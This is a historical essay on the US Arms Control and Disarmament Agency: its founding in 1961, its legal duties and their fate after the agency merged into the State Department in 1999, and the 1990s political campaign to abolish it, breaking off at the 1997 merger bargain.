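# The Abolition of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Loss of Arms Control Expertise

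## What arms control work is and why the United States had an agency for it

The United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was a small federal agency that Congress created in September 1961. It closed on 1 April 1999, when the State Department took over its functions and staff. The agency worked on arms control, which covers agreed limits on weapons and the work of negotiating, carrying out and checking them. It also worked on nonproliferation, the effort to stop more states or groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It usually had 200 to 300 people, according to law professor David Koplow in *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*.

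ACDA was a dedicated agency, meaning a government body with its own head, budget and staff that works on only one risk or policy field. Ruggieri (1971), who interviewed its first director, William Foster, for *The Man Who Made Arms Control 'Respectable'*, noted that ACDA was still the only government agency of its kind in the world a decade after its founding. Other governments left arms control to their foreign and defense ministries, and the United States had done much the same until 1961.

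### One treaty, four kinds of work

Arms control work consists of research, negotiation, implementation and verification. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground, shows who does each kind of work.

The research behind it was about telling underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes. The three governments had been trying to ban all nuclear tests since 1958, but an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The detection system their scientists worked out that year relied on many stations close to wherever a test might happen, and it would have been slow and expensive to build. In 1959 the Defense Department began Project Vela, a research program on detecting and identifying explosions. It had cost about $90 million by September 1962, when Foster described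 it to senators in the hearings published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962).

ACDA did not run Vela, but in June 1962 it asked the Defense Department what the program's results meant for a treaty, and the answer changed the American proposal. Instruments could now detect tremors from much farther away, so monitoring would need fewer stations and could rely mainly on those outside Soviet territory. Earlier estimates of how many Soviet earthquakes might be mistaken for explosions had also been several times too high, so fewer inspections would be needed on Soviet soil. Some were still necessary because seismic data alone could not always distinguish an earthquake from an explosion. The United States needed no inspections to monitor tests in the air, in space or under water, which is why the 1963 treaty banned those tests but not underground ones.

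Negotiation starts inside a government, well before diplomats meet. James Goodby describes this stage from his time on the agency's staff in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. Over the summer of 1962, ACDA wrote two draft treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and one exempting underground tests. Alan Neidle, an agency lawyer, wrote most of the limited version, and Goodby gave an early text to the British embassy on 4 July. Both drafts then went to the Committee of Principals, where the heads of the State and Defense Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and several other bodies debated the American position before the President decided. The committee spent most of its time on the comprehensive draft, with its inspection procedures, and approved the limited one almost without discussion.

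American and British diplomats presented both texts in Geneva on 27 August 1962, and the Soviet Union rejected both immediately. Further talks in New York in January 1963 broke down over the number of inspections allowed each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, believed that an American negotiator had privately said three would be enough, while the United States had recently been asking for twenty. In April, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, revived the matter with a joint letter that borrowed from an ACDA draft and proposed sending special envoys to Moscow. The envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, negotiated from 15 to 25 July, using one of the texts presented the previous August.

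Implementation means doing what a treaty requires, and the 1963 treaty required little. The Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American warheads, had to keep its tests underground. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had confirmed before the Moscow talks that the treaty's wording allowed underground tests. Nobody had to dismantle anything or receive inspectors. Later treaties took far more work to implement. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two governments had a standing commission to settle how inspections would work. According to an account on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, the commission's members signed a memorandum in December 1989 that had six annexes and covered details as small as the housing and feeding of inspectors. The American inspectors came from an agency of the Defense Department.

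Verification means checking whether the parties are keeping an agreement, using satellites, data exchanges, inspections and other means. The Defense Department ran the sensors for test bans. The CIA had advised that monitoring the limited ban looked feasible, though it was skeptical about a comprehensive one. Somebody also has to decide what a sensor's signal means and what to do about it. In June 1963, according to Goodby, American instruments picked up what might have been a Soviet explosion in the atmosphere. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, suggested a White House statement and a message to the Soviet foreign minister. Macmillan advised silence, and Kennedy agreed. Once a treaty is in force, the official judgment of whether a party has kept its obligations is called compliance assessment, which later became one of ACDA's duties.

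### Why neither State nor Defense

The United States first tried putting its disarmament work inside the State Department. In late 1959 President Eisenhower asked for a study of how the government should organize this work. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, wanted a policy office close to the President, with the State Department handling only the negotiations. Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted both policy and negotiations in his department, and he won with the Defense Department's support, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The State Department announced the new US Disarmament Administration on 9 September 1960, two months before the presidential election. Kennedy was campaigning on the charge that the administration had neglected disarmament. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986),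 he said that fewer than 100 people in government were studying it.

The new office had perhaps 40 or 50 people. One of them was Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau. His recollections appear in *Stopping the Madness Through Arms Control and Disarmament* (2016), published by ADST, an association that collects diplomats' oral histories. He did not want the job because he thought disarmament was making no progress and suspected that his superiors were trying to get rid of him. They told him, more or less, that he would have no other post if he refused.

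Senator Edmund Muskie (1961) also criticized the old arrangement in *Creation of U.S. Agency for Arms Control and Disarmament*. He mostly blamed Moscow for the lack of progress, but he told the Senate that American negotiators had often been badly prepared. Agencies had disagreed about what the policy was, and nobody had the job of settling these disagreements. Kennedy had asked John McCloy, a Republican lawyer who had run the American occupation administration in Germany, to study the problem for five months. On McCloy's advice, Kennedy (1961) asked for a new agency with more people, a wider range of skills and more authority in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*. Its director would have direct access to the President, but would have to tell the Secretary of State when he used it and what he had said.

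Spurgeon Keeny gave the clearest explanation for creating a new agency instead of enlarging an existing department in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* (1997). He wrote that Kennedy's advisers had ruled out the State Department because its diplomats were preoccupied with relations with client states, and the Defense Department because it sought security by building weapons. Keeny was defending an agency that was about to disappear, and his account oversimplifies the events. For example, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, supported a comprehensive test ban.

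Still, the record of the test ban talks mostly supports Keeny. In 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk preferred a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and he hoped to go to Moscow himself to discuss wider disputes. The department's European bureau was working on a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. The Atomic Energy Commission disliked any ban that would stop underground tests, and in July the heads of the armed services each declared that even the limited treaty was contrary to the national interest. These were defensible positions for people with those responsibilities, and Goodby says so about Rusk's. But he argues that each of them made the test ban a lower priority, and he thinks it likely that without ACDA the key decisions would have slipped to a second Kennedy term. He says the same about Macmillan's lobbying, though, and he was a participant with a stake in the story,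 so the agency's share of the credit is hard to determine.

Some in Congress feared instead that a separate agency would fill up with enthusiasts. Michael Krepon's *ACDA* quotes Robert Lovett, a former Secretary of Defense, warning in testimony that it might become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks". According to Sonnenfeldt, the words "arms control" were added to the agency's name as a concession to members who found disarmament kooky. Senator Barry Goldwater tried to take away the agency's power to conduct or sponsor studies, but the Senate narrowly rejected his amendment, by 46 votes to 43 (Voteview, *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 177*). The amendment would have undercut the plan in a draft of Kennedy's message, the White House's *Letter from President Transmitting Disarmament Agency Bill to Congress*. The draft had insisted on a separate budget and money for research, so that the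 agency would not depend mainly on other departments for the facts behind its proposals.

McCloy's bill became law on 26 September 1961 as the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961). It made the agency's director the principal adviser on arms control to both the President and the Secretary of State, but it also put him under the Secretary's direction. Foster called the State Department the agency's "landlord", and Krepon, who worked at ACDA under President Carter, remembers that the agency never felt independent.

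### The main agreements, 1963 to 1997

The dates below are years of signature unless the entry says otherwise.

- 1963: Limited Test Ban Treaty.
- 1967: Outer Space Treaty, which among other things keeps nuclear weapons out of orbit.
- 1968: Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.
- 1972: The first strategic arms limitation accords (SALT I), including the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty; also the Biological Weapons Convention.
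- 1979: SALT II, which the Senate never approved.
- 1987: Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles.
- 1990: Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons.
- 1991: START I, which cut long-range nuclear forces.
- 1992: Open Skies Treaty, on unarmed observation flights.
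- 1993: START II, which never took effect, and the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- 1995: The parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely.
- 1996: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the United States signed but has not ratified.
- 1997: The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it took effect.

ACDA took part in nearly all of these, but its influence varied widely. During SALT I, its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation while Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, made separate arrangements from the White House without telling him. As the Soviet Union was collapsing, President George H. W. Bush and Secretary of State James Baker moved quickly with a handful of senior officials and bypassed the agency entirely, as Keeny conceded.

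### The lull after 1991

Half of the list falls in the 1990s, even though political interest in the subject declined in that decade. It was a lull, a period in which a risk seems to have receded and attention to it falls. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that with the Soviet Union gone and so many treaties already signed, too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. Koplow writes that the agency struggled on for several years with minimal funding and with its senior posts awaiting Senate confirmation. Keeny also wrote of declining budgets.

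The Heritage argument is reasonable about negotiation, though even there the 1995 and 1996 entries count against it. It overlooks other kinds of work, such as the years of implementation and verification that follow a signed treaty. The treaties of 1987 to 1993 relied on inspectors more than earlier ones had, so the workload rose in some places while attention to arms control fell. The Defense Department's On-Site Inspection Agency grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994, according to Joseph Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. START I did not take effect until December 1994 because the Soviet collapse had left four successor states to bring into it. Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the inspection agency explained that Washington first waited for Ukraine to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons.

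### Specialists in a department of diplomats

The State Department, which eventually absorbed ACDA's staff, is organized mainly into bureaus, each usually led by an assistant secretary. Some bureaus cover regions, such as Europe, and others cover subjects, such as arms control. Their staff come from two career systems. Members of the Foreign Service are diplomats who move to a new post every few years, at home or abroad, and keep their rank when they move. They advance by showing that they can do many jobs in many places. Members of the Civil Service are specialists who stay in post. Their grade is attached to the job, so they usually have to find a different job to move up.

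Arms control fits awkwardly into both the Foreign Service and the civil service. The test ban talks lasted five years, longer than a normal diplomatic posting, and a Foreign Service officer who stayed throughout would have passed up the variety that promotion boards reward. A civil servant could stay, but would be working in a department whose most prestigious posts are in embassies. ACDA's statute let it hire its own civil servants, employ Foreign Service personnel and borrow military officers. It also recruited the kind of scientific team that Goodby thought the State Department lacked. When ACDA was merged into the State Department, Keeny feared for these people because the department had its diplomats' careers to look after.

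They had learned some of their skills through practice, and written records do not fully capture such tacit knowledge. Sonnenfeldt had studied the Soviet Union from documents for years, yet he found it "extremely helpful" to sit across from Soviet officials and learn their style and mentality.

On 31 March 1999, ACDA's last day, the official in charge of the merger said the State Department was about to receive negotiators, technical experts, lawyers and "a great deal of historical knowledge" about the treaties, according to the briefing reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Absorption of ACDA Into State Department* (1999). On paper, almost everything was moving to the department. What does a government lose when it closes the agency dedicated to a risk during a lull in that risk?

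## The agency's legal duties and what became of each

Congress listed ACDA's duties in 1961, changed the list more than a dozen times, and reviewed it again in 1998, when it abolished the agency. It transferred nearly all the tasks to the Secretary of State. Most of the provisions it repealed outright had helped ACDA, a small agency, argue with large departments.

### The duties of 1961 and later additions

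Congress gave ACDA four main functions in the 1961 Act. The agency was to conduct and coordinate research, prepare and manage American participation in negotiations, inform the public, and prepare or run any control systems (inspection and monitoring arrangements) that a treaty might create.

The law gave its most detailed instructions on research. The director had to build "a fund of theoretical and practical knowledge" about disarmament, and Congress named twelve subjects for study. They included ways of detecting nuclear tests, the training of staff for future inspection systems, accidental wars, and the problems disarmament would cause for industry. Another was analyzing national budgets to work out what each country spent on arms. Congress later required ACDA to publish these spending figures every year.

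For negotiations, the director could deal with foreign governments and write to American embassies in the Secretary of State's name. For public information, he supplied official positions to the United States Information Agency, which explained American policy abroad. The Defense Department's new On-Site Inspection Agency, rather than ACDA, ran the largest control system of ACDA's lifetime, which brought inspectors to Soviet missile sites in 1988 under the INF Treaty. The inspection agency's duties appear in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

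The director was also the government's principal adviser on arms control, and two provisions supported him in that role. Section 35 of the Act authorized but did not require the President to set up procedures for settling disputes between ACDA and other agencies, including a way for the director's view on a major question to reach the President. The President could also appoint a General Advisory Committee of up to fifteen people, subject to Senate approval. The committee had to meet at least twice a year and advised the director, the Secretary of State, and the President.

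Congress also limited the agency. Nothing in the Act allowed the government to reduce its forces without a treaty or a new law. In 1963 Congress added that the Act did not authorize interference with private gun ownership. That clause was dropped in 1994, and Congress restored it in 1998 in the same law that abolished ACDA, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

Section 37, added in 1977, required the director to report to Congress on whether arms control proposals and agreements could be verified. Under the 1994 wording, he had to assume that the other side would use every form of concealment the agreement did not expressly forbid.

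The Atomic Energy Act, as Congress amended it in 1978, gave the ACDA director another duty. The United States needs a formal cooperation agreement before it exports reactors or nuclear fuel to another country. For each proposed agreement, the director wrote the President an assessment of whether its safeguards would keep American help out of a weapons program. The Secretary of State now writes that assessment, so the department that leads the negotiation also judges the result.

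### Arms control impact statements, 1975 to 1994

Arms control impact statements ended five years before the agency was abolished. They originated in a House subcommittee's 1974 review of ACDA. Many in Congress felt the agency had lost influence, and the subcommittee recorded complaints that ACDA was too conventional and too timid in contesting government policy.

In November 1975 Congress added section 36 to the Act. It required the executive branch to attach "a complete statement" of the effect on arms control policy and negotiations to its funding requests for certain programs. The rule covered all nuclear weapons programs and any other military program that would cost more than $250 million in total or $50 million in a year. It also covered any other program that the National Security Council, the President's committee for foreign and defense policy, considered significant on the ACDA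 director's advice. Agencies had to give the director full and timely access to the details.

Elmer Staats (1977), who headed the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the first two rounds in *Statements That Analyze Effects Of Proposed Programs On Arms Control Need Improvement*. He concluded that they had achieved none of Congress's three aims, which were to have the executive branch consider arms control systematically, to give lawmakers better information about weapons programs, and to increase ACDA's influence.

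The first statements reached Congress in August 1976, after it had already authorized the year's defense budget. There were 16, although an ACDA official estimated that 70 programs might legally need one. Most were no longer than a paragraph and emphasized the weapon's advantages. The second set, in January 1977, had 26 statements and a list of 76 other programs that supposedly had no obvious effect on arms control. The Congressional Research Service thought about half of those 76 also needed statements.

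Some of the trouble came from the wording of Section 36. Defense officials took "negotiations" to mean formal talks already under way, so they saw no need to discuss a weapon that might rule out a future agreement. ACDA and the National Security Council's staff wanted to consider future talks too, but they lost. The agencies also disagreed about the phrase "weapons systems or technology". The Defense Department and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which was then responsible for nuclear warheads, argued that "weapons" applied to both nouns. ACDA argued that it applied only to "systems". Under that reading, the section would also have covered civilian work such as separating isotopes with lasers.

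The main problem was that the departments running the programs had to supply the arguments against those programs, and clearer wording would not have solved it. In the first year the departments wrote the drafts themselves. They expected critics to use whatever they disclosed, and one Defense official complained that Congress had "asked us to shoot ourselves in the foot".

ACDA did not press the matter because it relied on the Defense Department for information it needed in actual negotiations, and its officials did not want to risk losing that information for the sake of the statements. Relations may have suffered anyway. According to an ACDA official, Defense staff who used to answer questions by telephone began to insist on meetings, and they sometimes let ACDA analysts read a document but not take notes. The second round took 6,400 hours of ACDA staff time, about three people's work for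 a year, and staff spent much of it arguing with other agencies about what the law required.

Staats still thought the idea was worth keeping and wanted ACDA to take the lead. He read ten of ACDA's internal analyses and found that they were longer than the statements Congress received but contained few additional criticisms, so having ACDA write the statements might not have changed them much.

The Carter administration promised that ACDA would do most of the work on the next round of statements and that the agencies would agree on criteria. In 1978 Congress settled the argument over "technology" in ACDA's favor by rewriting the phrase to cover any technology with potential military application. The requirement lasted another sixteen years, but Staats's findings do not show whether the later statements were better.

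Congress repealed the requirement for arms control impact statements in 1994. What remains of section 36, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Arms control information*, requires agencies to give the Secretary of State details of their weapons proposals. No one has to analyze how those proposals would affect arms control or send Congress an analysis.

### The 1994 amendments

Oddly, Congress dropped the impact statements in a law intended to strengthen ACDA. In June 1993 the Senate had received two rival bills, one to strengthen the agency and the other to abolish it and divide its work between the State and Defense Departments. The index to the Congressional Record lists both under *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. Congress took the first approach in *Public Law 103-236* (1994).

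The law made the director principal adviser to the National Security Council as well as to the President and the Secretary of State. He was to attend every council meeting on arms control, weapons procurement, arms sales or the defense budget. The law gave ACDA primary responsibility for managing all arms control negotiations and American participation in the bodies that carry out treaties. Its staff were to take part in each agreement from negotiation through implementation. They also gained a place in every interagency group that reviewed US compliance with its own commitments.

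The director had to keep a detailed record of each negotiation, including instructions, drafts and notes of conversations. This was a sensible precaution in case negotiators left, though written records cannot capture all of their tacit knowledge. He also acquired a say in arms exports. Officials had to coordinate their licensing decisions with him, and he could recommend that the President refuse a license.

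Other parts of the law were less favorable to ACDA. Congress declared that preventing proliferation was a fundamental national goal, but it gave ACDA the lead on nonproliferation only "whenever directed by the President". It replaced the General Advisory Committee with a Scientific and Policy Advisory Committee, required most of the members to be scientists, and limited the committee's life to two years. The director also had to report by the end of 1995 on what he had done to revitalize the agency.

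These gains in legal standing did not oblige a President to listen. Kissinger had bypassed Gerard Smith during SALT I even though Smith was principal adviser. The guaranteed seat at the council lasted less than five years.

### What Congress did in 1998

Congress abolished ACDA as part of a large spending law that President Clinton signed on 21 October 1998 (Nowels, 1998, *Foreign Policy Agency Reorganization in the 105th Congress*). The provision after the abolition in the U.S. Code transferred all functions of the agency and its director to the Secretary of State. Another changed references to ACDA in older laws, executive orders and agreements into references to the State Department, unless Congress had provided otherwise.

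The law's stated purposes, in *22 USC 6501*, included "preserving the special missions and skills of these agencies". Under *22 USC 6601*, a reorganization plan had to move ACDA's personnel along with its functions. But Congress also deleted the original argument for having an agency, its 1961 declaration that "a central organization charged by statute with primary responsibility" could best handle arms control policy. The old wording survives only in the historical notes of the U.S. Code.

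The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1999) repealed its own public regulations so that they would not duplicate the State Department's. Its last director, John Holum, signed the repeal rule on 29 March 1999. Some traces of the agency remain 27 years after it closed, such as a 1989 provision in the U.S. Code that requires "the Agency" to maintain a database on verification methods.

The table below shows the legal position of each duty. "State" means the Secretary of State or the department.

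| Duty | What happened to it | Who holds it now | Place in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Passed to State | State | 22 U.S. Code § 2571 |
| Annual report on arms control studies | Lapsed in May 2000 | Nobody | 22 U.S. Code § 2579 |
| Managing negotiations | Passed to State | State | 22 U.S. Code § 2574 |
| Public information | Passed to State | State | 22 U.S. Code § 2551 |
| Control systems | Passed to State | State, with inspectors from the Defense Department | 22 U.S. Code § 2574 |
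| Advice to the President | Passed to State; Congress repealed the director's post | State | 22 U.S. Code § 2573 |
| Procedure for disputes between agencies | Congress repealed it in 1998 | Nobody | 22 U.S. Code § 2575 |
| General Advisory Committee | Congress replaced it in 1994 and repealed the provision in 1998 | State may set up an advisory board | 22 U.S. Code § 2581 |
| Impact statements | Congress repealed them in 1994 | Nobody; State still receives information | 22 U.S. Code § 2576 |
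| Verifiability reports | Passed to State | State | 22 U.S. Code § 2577 |
| Verification database | Passed to State | State | 22 U.S. Code § 2577a |
| Negotiating records | Passed to State | State | 22 U.S. Code § 2578 |
| Annual compliance report | Passed to State, which continued to produce it | State prepares it; the President submits it | 22 U.S. Code § 2593a |
| Military expenditure and arms transfer data | Passed to State; Congress repealed the requirement in December 2021 | Nobody | 22 U.S. Code § 2593b |
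| Assessments of nuclear cooperation agreements | Passed to State | State | 42 U.S. Code § 2153 |

### Duties on paper and duties in practice

The table overstates what survived, because a duty can stay in the Code for decades without anyone doing much to carry it out. The annual compliance report is the clearest case of a duty that State kept performing. In it, the government assesses its own compliance and that of other countries. ACDA's director prepared the report after consulting other agencies until the Secretary of State took over in 1999. The Secretary also needs the agreement of the head of the intelligence community, whom the director only had to consult.

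Congress has strengthened this reporting requirement since abolition through amendments recorded in the U.S. Code. In 1999 it required the department to identify every open question about another country's compliance and to keep discussing significant ones until they were resolved. In July 2014, about three months after the legal deadline of 15 April, the department reported that Russia was violating the INF Treaty by possessing, producing or testing a banned cruise missile. The following year Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to send his own assessment by 15 June whenever the President missed the April deadline. Since 2016 the report has also had commercial consequences. The Treasury must name people and companies that contributed to another country's violations, and federal agencies may not buy from them unless the President grants a waiver or another exception applies.

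The State Department has also used its authority to negotiate, most visibly for New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The military expenditure series has ended. Congress removed the legal requirement to publish it more than 22 years after ACDA was abolished.

It is harder to tell what happened to research. The U.S. Code's *Research, development and other studies* still directs the Secretary of State, in place of the agency's director, to build up a fund of knowledge. But the annual report to Congress on the government's arms control studies ended in May 2000, under a general law that ended many recurring reports. Congress no longer receives a regular account of the research as a whole, though it can still ask how much the department spends on verification research and how many people each agency assigns to verification full time.

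The department also kept some ways to bring in experts. Under the U.S. Code, it may hire technical specialists outside the normal civil service rules for up to a tenth of its arms control positions. It must also run a program for visiting scholars, which Congress created for ACDA in 1983. These provisions let the department bring in scientists, but they do not show how many it has hired.

### Protections that belonged to the agency

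Several provisions could not move to the State Department because they governed ACDA's relations with it and with other departments. These included the dispute procedure and ACDA's guaranteed places in negotiations and compliance reviews. Congress removed both guarantees in 1998. A State Department specialist can still take part in negotiations and reviews, but only if the department sends them.

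The 1998 Act preserved a role at National Security Council meetings but weakened it. The Act made the new Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security a senior adviser to the President and the Secretary of State. The under secretary may attend council meetings, subject to the President's direction, whereas the ACDA director had a legal duty to attend. The State Department issues the arms export licenses that ACDA's director could oppose, so abolishing the agency removed an objector from outside the department.

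ACDA also lost its separate budget provisions, including rules on moving money between programs. Arms control now has to compete for funds within a much larger department. Congress repealed a 1983 provision on specialists fluent in Russian and removed the reference to a chief science adviser from the U.S. Code. A board made up of ACDA's director and all living former directors no longer selects visiting scholars. The loss of ACDA's own inspector general probably mattered less, since the State Department already had one.

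These protections had limits. The President never had to create the dispute procedure, and ACDA had been reluctant to use its right to information during the quarrel over impact statements. A Secretary of State also has far more influence than any ACDA director had, so one who cares about arms control can do more with the same legal duties. The risk is a Secretary who doesn't care about it, because the official best placed to object is now a subordinate who attends the council only if the President allows it.

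## How the agency was abolished, 1992 to 1999

State Department officials were proposing to absorb ACDA by 1992, six years before Congress agreed. The Clinton administration rejected the idea in 1993 and again in early 1995, and in April 1996 the President vetoed a bill that would probably have closed the agency. A year later he announced the merger, six days before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Participants still disagree about whether he agreed to it in exchange for Senate support for the treaty or because his Secretaries of State had wanted it all along.

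### Decline and reprieve, 1992 to 1994

In December 1992 the State Department's inspector general reported that ACDA had "lost ground to other agencies in recent years", a line the Heritage Foundation later quoted. Congress had ordered the study, and a panel of past and present officials led by retired ambassador James Goodby wrote it, according to Arms Control Today's *Studies offer alternative futures for US arms control agency*. The reviewers spoke to hundreds of experts, who disagreed on what ACDA should do and even on whether the government needed a separate arms control agency.

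Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican who wanted to close ACDA, went through the findings duty by duty in *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future* (1994). Within a decade of 1961, arms control had become important to presidents, and the Secretaries of State and Defense and the national security adviser had come to dominate it. An ACDA director later agreed that State Department people should lead the principal negotiations, which badly harmed the agency. ACDA had also never been able to build the body of knowledge that Congress asked for.

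The Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, described much the same decline in *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992). Experienced staff were leaving, often for other parts of the government, and foreign officials increasingly took their arms control business elsewhere. But Stimson also credited ACDA with leading the American staff work on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and doubted that the treaty would have been ready for signature the next month without the agency. It said other departments had weak records on nonproliferation and implementing treaties, and saw no reason to expect better if ACDA closed.

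Hatch conceded that the inspector general wanted to revive ACDA, not dissolve it. Clinton agreed with the inspector general and decided on 3 July 1993 to "strengthen and revitalize" the agency, as he told Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* (1994). GAO's *ACDA Revitalization* (1993) noted that he was following two independent studies. His decision led to the 1994 amendments, which gave the director stronger legal powers.

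Career diplomats had reached the opposite conclusion. Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador to the disarmament conference in Geneva at the time, described a State Department task force's 1992 report, *State 2000*, in an oral history published by ADST. He said it proposed that the department dismantle ACDA and put the agency's work under one of the department's under secretaries. Brian Atwood, who led Clinton's transition team at the department, received what was probably the same study. In *Remarks at DACOR*, Atwood (2026) recalled that it favored absorbing ACDA and the US Information Agency (USIA) but not the foreign aid agency, USAID. Warren Christopher, Clinton's first Secretary of State, reportedly drew up a merger plan soon after taking office. The idea was therefore circulating in the State Department well before Republicans won Congress.

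### The case for abolition

Hatch made the fullest argument that ACDA duplicated work done elsewhere in the government. He counted more than 65 arms control professionals in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, more than 300 people in the Air Force, about 100 analysts on a CIA arms control staff and several hundred people in Energy Department programs. He said the State Department had more people working on arms control than ACDA did. Closing ACDA would cut the government's arms control spending by only about 10 percent.

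Hatch's numbers show that expertise had spread, which Stimson also found. They are weaker evidence of duplication, because an Air Force researcher and a CIA analyst do different jobs from an official who argues for a treaty in front of the President. Some may also be too high. Hatch put the number of professionals at the On-Site Inspection Agency at more than 1,000, but according to Harahan's history, the agency had grown to 760 people by 1994.

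Hatch also attacked ACDA's own list of 62 current activities and accomplishments. He granted that the agency had contributed to the Chemical Weapons Convention and to international nuclear inspections, but argued that it played a minor part in most of the items. His favorite example was an inspection trip to Antarctica. The team on the previous trip, in 1989, had recorded that a French research station held a shotgun and a flare pistol.

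He had a stronger argument when he asked why arms control needed its own agency. Terrorism, human rights and international law are complex too, and the government handled them through ordinary departments. Dean Rust, who had worked at ACDA for about 25 years and preferred an independent agency, made much the same point to his colleagues about human rights and drugs.

The Heritage Foundation argued that too little was left to negotiate. It also objected to having an agency whose job was to advocate arms control, which it saw as only one way of protecting the country. John Tierney, who wrote its paper, had been a special assistant at ACDA from 1981 to 1993. He wanted to move negotiations to the State Department, treaty implementation to the Defense Department and technical questions to the Energy Department. But he also wanted two new commissions, one on verification and compliance and one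 on nonproliferation, with ACDA experts on their staffs. The commissions were to be independent so that they would be free of the biases and pressures inside executive agencies. Kennedy's advisers had given a similar reason for creating ACDA.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that under Hatch's bill of June 1993, about 30 of ACDA's 220 employees would move to other departments, and the rest would lose their jobs, retire or find other federal work. The office estimated savings of $171 million by 1998. The 1999 merger instead moved the staff to the State Department and saved far less.

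### The case for keeping it

Clinton himself stated the defenders' position in July 1995. He wrote in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report* (1995) that, after two reviews, it was clear to him that sound policy required an independent, specialized and technically competent agency. He credited the idea to Dean Rusk, Kennedy's Secretary of State, who believed a President needed arms control analysis that no other department had filtered.

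The defenders had two good examples. In the 1960s ACDA pressed for the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the State Department sided with friendly countries that hoped to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. Later, ACDA argued that the President could no longer certify, as American aid required, that Pakistan was not seeking a nuclear weapon. The State Department resisted to protect relations with Pakistan, but President George H. W. Bush eventually sided with ACDA. John Holum, the agency's last director, described both disputes on its last day, in a briefing published as USIS Washington File's *Holum on State, ACDA Integration, March 31* (1999). He added that ACDA usually quarreled with the State Department's regional officials and seldom with its nonproliferation experts.

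This answers Hatch better than any headcount because it concerns who can take a disagreement to the President. It does not show that ACDA often did so. The Arms Control Association's *Not with a bang but a whimper* laments the agency's end but admits that ACDA's directors under President Reagan opposed arms control as often as they advocated it.

### Senator Helms's campaign, 1995 and 1996

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and Jesse Helms of North Carolina became chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. At about the same time, Christopher proposed merging ACDA, USIA and USAID into the State Department. A 15-page memo by his staff called the agencies "increasingly redundant, bloated and unresponsive to policy makers", according to an opinion article by Marc Thiessen, a former Helms aide, reprinted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Washington Post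 Exposes Democrats' Hypocritical Flip-Flop on USAID Reorganization* (2025). The heads of the three agencies fought the plan. Vice President Al Gore, who was running a program to "reinvent" government, had rejected it by early February 1995.

Helms then adopted the idea of abolishing ACDA. In an opinion article in *Foreign Policy*, Helms (1995) promised to support Christopher "against the bureaucrats" and called ACDA a relic of the Cold War. He wanted to keep its nonproliferation work but dismantle the organization. His bill would have divided ACDA's responsibilities between the State and Defense Departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Mega-State Department?*.

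The House voted in June 1995 to abolish all three agencies, but Senate Democrats blocked Helms's version. Government Executive's *Diplomatic Disorder* (1996) reported that he closed his committee for almost four months to force a decision. In December the Senate settled for budget savings without abolishing any agency. House and Senate negotiators then agreed that the President must eliminate one agency of his choice, and Nowels notes that most people assumed he would choose ACDA. Clinton vetoed the bill on 12 April 1996, partly because it limited his power to organize his own agencies. Helms told the agencies' employees not to celebrate, since they had "been given only a stay of execution".

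Holum had won his fight inside the administration to keep ACDA, but the agency was weaker afterwards. A Senate subcommittee had voted to cut its 1996 budget 58 percent below the 1995 level. The final cuts were smaller, but in its last year ACDA had $41.5 million, about a third less than the $61.2 million Heritage reported in 1995. Ledogar remembered that the best people began to leave because they could see no future there. Few people wanted the senior posts, since the Senate might not confirm them.

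### The bargain of 1997

By early 1997 all four of ACDA's assistant director posts were vacant. Holum wrote in *Arms Control Reorganization, Then and Now* (2005) that Helms, who had just won another term, would clearly hold up any nominations. Holum therefore began talking to Madeleine Albright, the new Secretary of State, about a "friendly merger," while keeping open the option of independence. The Arms Control Association blamed the administration for the vacancies and said it had also excluded ACDA from important meetings. Both explanations may be right, since a White House has little reason to spend effort on nominees whom a committee chairman will not consider.

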